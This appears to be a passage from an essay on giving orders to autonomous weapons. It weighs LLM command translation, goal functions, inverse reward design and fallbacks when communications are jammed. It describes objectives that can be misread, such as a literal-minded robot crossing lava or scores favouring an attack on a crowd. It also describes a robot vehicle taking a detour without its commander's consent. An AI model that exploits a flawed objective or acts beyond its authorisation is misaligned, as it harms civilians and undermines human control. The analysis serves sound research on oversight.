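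Four small models each received ten commands. Gemma-2B handled all ten correctly. Qwen-2.5-7B failed every command about unknown vehicles, simultaneous events or forbidden requests. When told to send everything to the east gate at once, some models did so and left the other gates unguarded, which the rules prohibited.

Ten passes out of ten is limited evidence of reliability, because a system that fails a quarter of the time would still pass ten independent tests in a row about 6 percent of the time. The design also has two weaknesses that a better score wouldn't remove. The software picks rules by how closely their wording matches the command, so a rule that protects clinics might never reach the model if the command was "clear the north road". And a model that checks its own work is likely to repeat its own mistakes. Today's best models would probably do much better than these four, but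 a drone whose communications are jammed can only use a model that runs on its own hardware.

Checking a translation is also hard, because the tester has to know what the commander meant. In *OrbitTAMP* (2026), a spacecraft project, the researchers first write the mission specification, then generate a matching command from a template and test whether the language model recovers the specification. They therefore know the correct answer exactly, but the method tests only commands that already contain the whole intention. If an officer writes "vehicles" but means enemy vehicles, even a perfect translation would lack that restriction.

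Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) make a much broader proposal in *Law at the Speed of AI*. They want every AI agent to carry legal instruments whose clauses software evaluates each time the agent acts, using the law in force at that moment. A military mission plan could be one of these instruments, although they leave lethal weapons to a later paper. This would work very well for a clause such as "stop at 12:00", but somebody, or something, would still need to decide what counts as excessive in a clause such as "do no excessive harm".

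### Scoring outcomes

Dutch defence researchers have proposed giving the machine a goal function that scores each possible outcome so that the machine can choose the best one. *Telling autonomous systems what to do*, by Werkhoven, Kester and Neerincx, sets out early thinking on how people could keep meaningful control of such machines. *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* (2019) argues that society, with help from scientists, should write these functions explicitly. The scores are cardinal, meaning that the size of the difference between two scores matters as well as their order.

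Numerical scores would let the drone compare harm with gain, which the order for box K does not. Suppose destroying a tank scores 10 and each expected civilian death scores −4. The drone would strike a tank if it expected two deaths, for a total of 2, and hold fire if it expected three, for a total of −2. People could read the scores before the mission and object to them.

The same scoring could also favor a monstrous attack. If delaying ten tanks scored 100, firing into a crowd so that fleeing people blocked the road would have a positive total score even with 24 dead, at −4 per death. The law forbids that attack whatever it achieves, so a goal function needs absolute prohibitions alongside it, like those in the governor. Within those prohibitions, someone still has to choose the score for each death, and a tank's value changes during a battle.

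Scores can also be fragile in practice. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, describes a small robot that used scores to avoid harming people, and warns that a single typing error in such code could reverse the robot's priorities. Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven (2023), in *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI*, acknowledge that military AI can have serious downsides that are hard to predict, which is a problem for anyone who has to score outcomes in advance. TNO's *Meaningful human control in defence applications* reports a prototype system for delegating tasks to robots and a laboratory test that measures how much control people have. Both are useful, but neither shows that a goal function would pick lawful targets.

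### Treating the order as a clue

Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, assumes that the written objective is probably incomplete. The machine treats the objective as evidence of what its author wanted, and takes into account the situations the author had in mind when writing it.

In symbols, let w be the written objective, w* the intended one and M the setting the author was thinking of. The machine estimates

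P(w* | w, M) ∝ P(w | w*, M) × P(w*).

The middle term is high when following w in setting M would have produced good results as judged by w*. Many different intentions can meet this condition equally well, and the machine keeps all of them as candidates.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a simple simulated world. The designer had scored grass and paths but had not considered lava, because the practice maps had none. On a new map with lava, a robot that took the scores literally would drive across it if that route was shorter. A robot that used inverse reward design and planned cautiously usually went around the lava.

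Suppose the officer wrote "vehicles" while picturing a desert where only the army drives. "Strike vehicles" and "strike military vehicles" would have the same results there, so the order is equally good evidence for both readings. If the two readings started out equally likely and a bread van appears, the drone should assign a 50 percent chance that the officer wanted it hit. If a wanted strike is worth 1 and an unwanted one is worth −100, striking has an expected value of −49.5, so the drone holds fire.

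This method is the closest a machine comes to a human gunner who asks what the order meant, but it has two large gaps. First, the drone has to detect that the van is unlike anything the officer had in mind, which is difficult for recognition software with no "unknown" category. Second, the method recovers only what the officer intended, so if the officer presumed that everyone in box K was hostile, the drone would destroy the van.

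### What the rules can't settle

The main objection to all these proposals is that the law's central tests, distinction and proportionality, depend on context. Nallur argues that both are fundamentally difficult to assess, and therefore to turn into constraints, and that no known ethical governor could determine whether a response was proportionate. Arkin's prototype produced an answer only because people had supplied the target's importance and the table it used.

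Surrender is no easier to recognize. The governor's procedure has a branch for targets who have surrendered or been wounded, but it needs that information as an input. A tank that stops in a field may have broken down, or its crew may be giving up or waiting in ambush. Programmers can list signals such as white flags and raised hands, but frightened people improvise others.

Supporters can reply that the weapon doesn't have to make these judgements, only recognise when one is needed, hold fire and ask. Arkin and his colleagues similarly suggest giving operators no way to override a prohibition, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing". This reply is strong when a missed target can wait, as it usually can. But the system can also err by firing. If it mistakes a tractor for a troop carrier, the prohibitions might not apply, in which case it will fire.

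### When there is nobody to ask

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes that commanders give machines an intent and some limits, and leave the method to the machine. Its example is a fictional robot vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital, with instructions to "notify me with a recommendation" if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour of 7 percent, the message doesn't get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the decision afterwards. A weapon that had lost its radio link would also be unable to consult its commander before acting.

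This default is sensible for an ambulance, because waiting could kill the patient, but a weapon needs the opposite default, because nobody can undo a wrongful strike. The story also shows how easily an order can be unclear. "Notify me" could mean "tell me" or "ask me", and a commander may never have to decide which as long as the radio works.

If drones hold fire whenever they are jammed, the enemy's obvious response is to jam everything. Commanders then face the same temptation as in the Taiwan Strait, to loosen the order so that the drones never have to stop. However the order is worded, the officer has to decide before launch whether the drones should stop or carry on when they lose contact, and for how long.

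Speed causes a different problem. In the checkpoint simulation, the fastest model took 4.17 seconds on average from receiving a command to confirming that the robots had carried it out. A typical subsonic anti-ship missile covers more than a kilometre in that time. This leaves no time for consultation before a ship's gun fires, and holding fire may kill the crew. The reply is weakest here, because a missed target can't wait. These cases also need the least judgement, since a missile can't surrender and civilians are rarely near it. They still need some: in 2003 a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado after mistaking it for a missile.

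### When a condition fails unnoticed

The hardest problem is that a weapon's software may have high confidence in a wrong identification. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that identifies cardboard wheels as an enemy truck with 95 percent confidence, or that identifies every vehicle as a truck because of fog. An instruction to hold fire when confidence is low has no effect in either case.

Two tests that use the same blurred picture tend to make the same mistakes, so a separate check for civilians has the same weakness as a second munition sent to check the first. The abort condition should use a different source where possible, such as a second aircraft or someone watching the road.

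For conditions that no sensor on the drone can measure, the officer can require the drone to receive a fresh signal every few minutes to keep its authority to strike. If the signal stopped, because of jamming or because a worried operator stopped sending it, the authority would lapse without anyone having to cancel the order. Engineers use similar timers to shut down machinery when a controller stops responding.

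Even this depends on what the operator knows. Suppose the enemy army uses one of its troop carriers to evacuate villagers from box K. From above, it looks exactly like a carrier taking soldiers to the front. There is no other traffic, the survey is ten minutes old, the signal is strong and the drone registers no uncertainty. The people who loaded the carrier know who is inside, but they have no way to tell the drone's operator.
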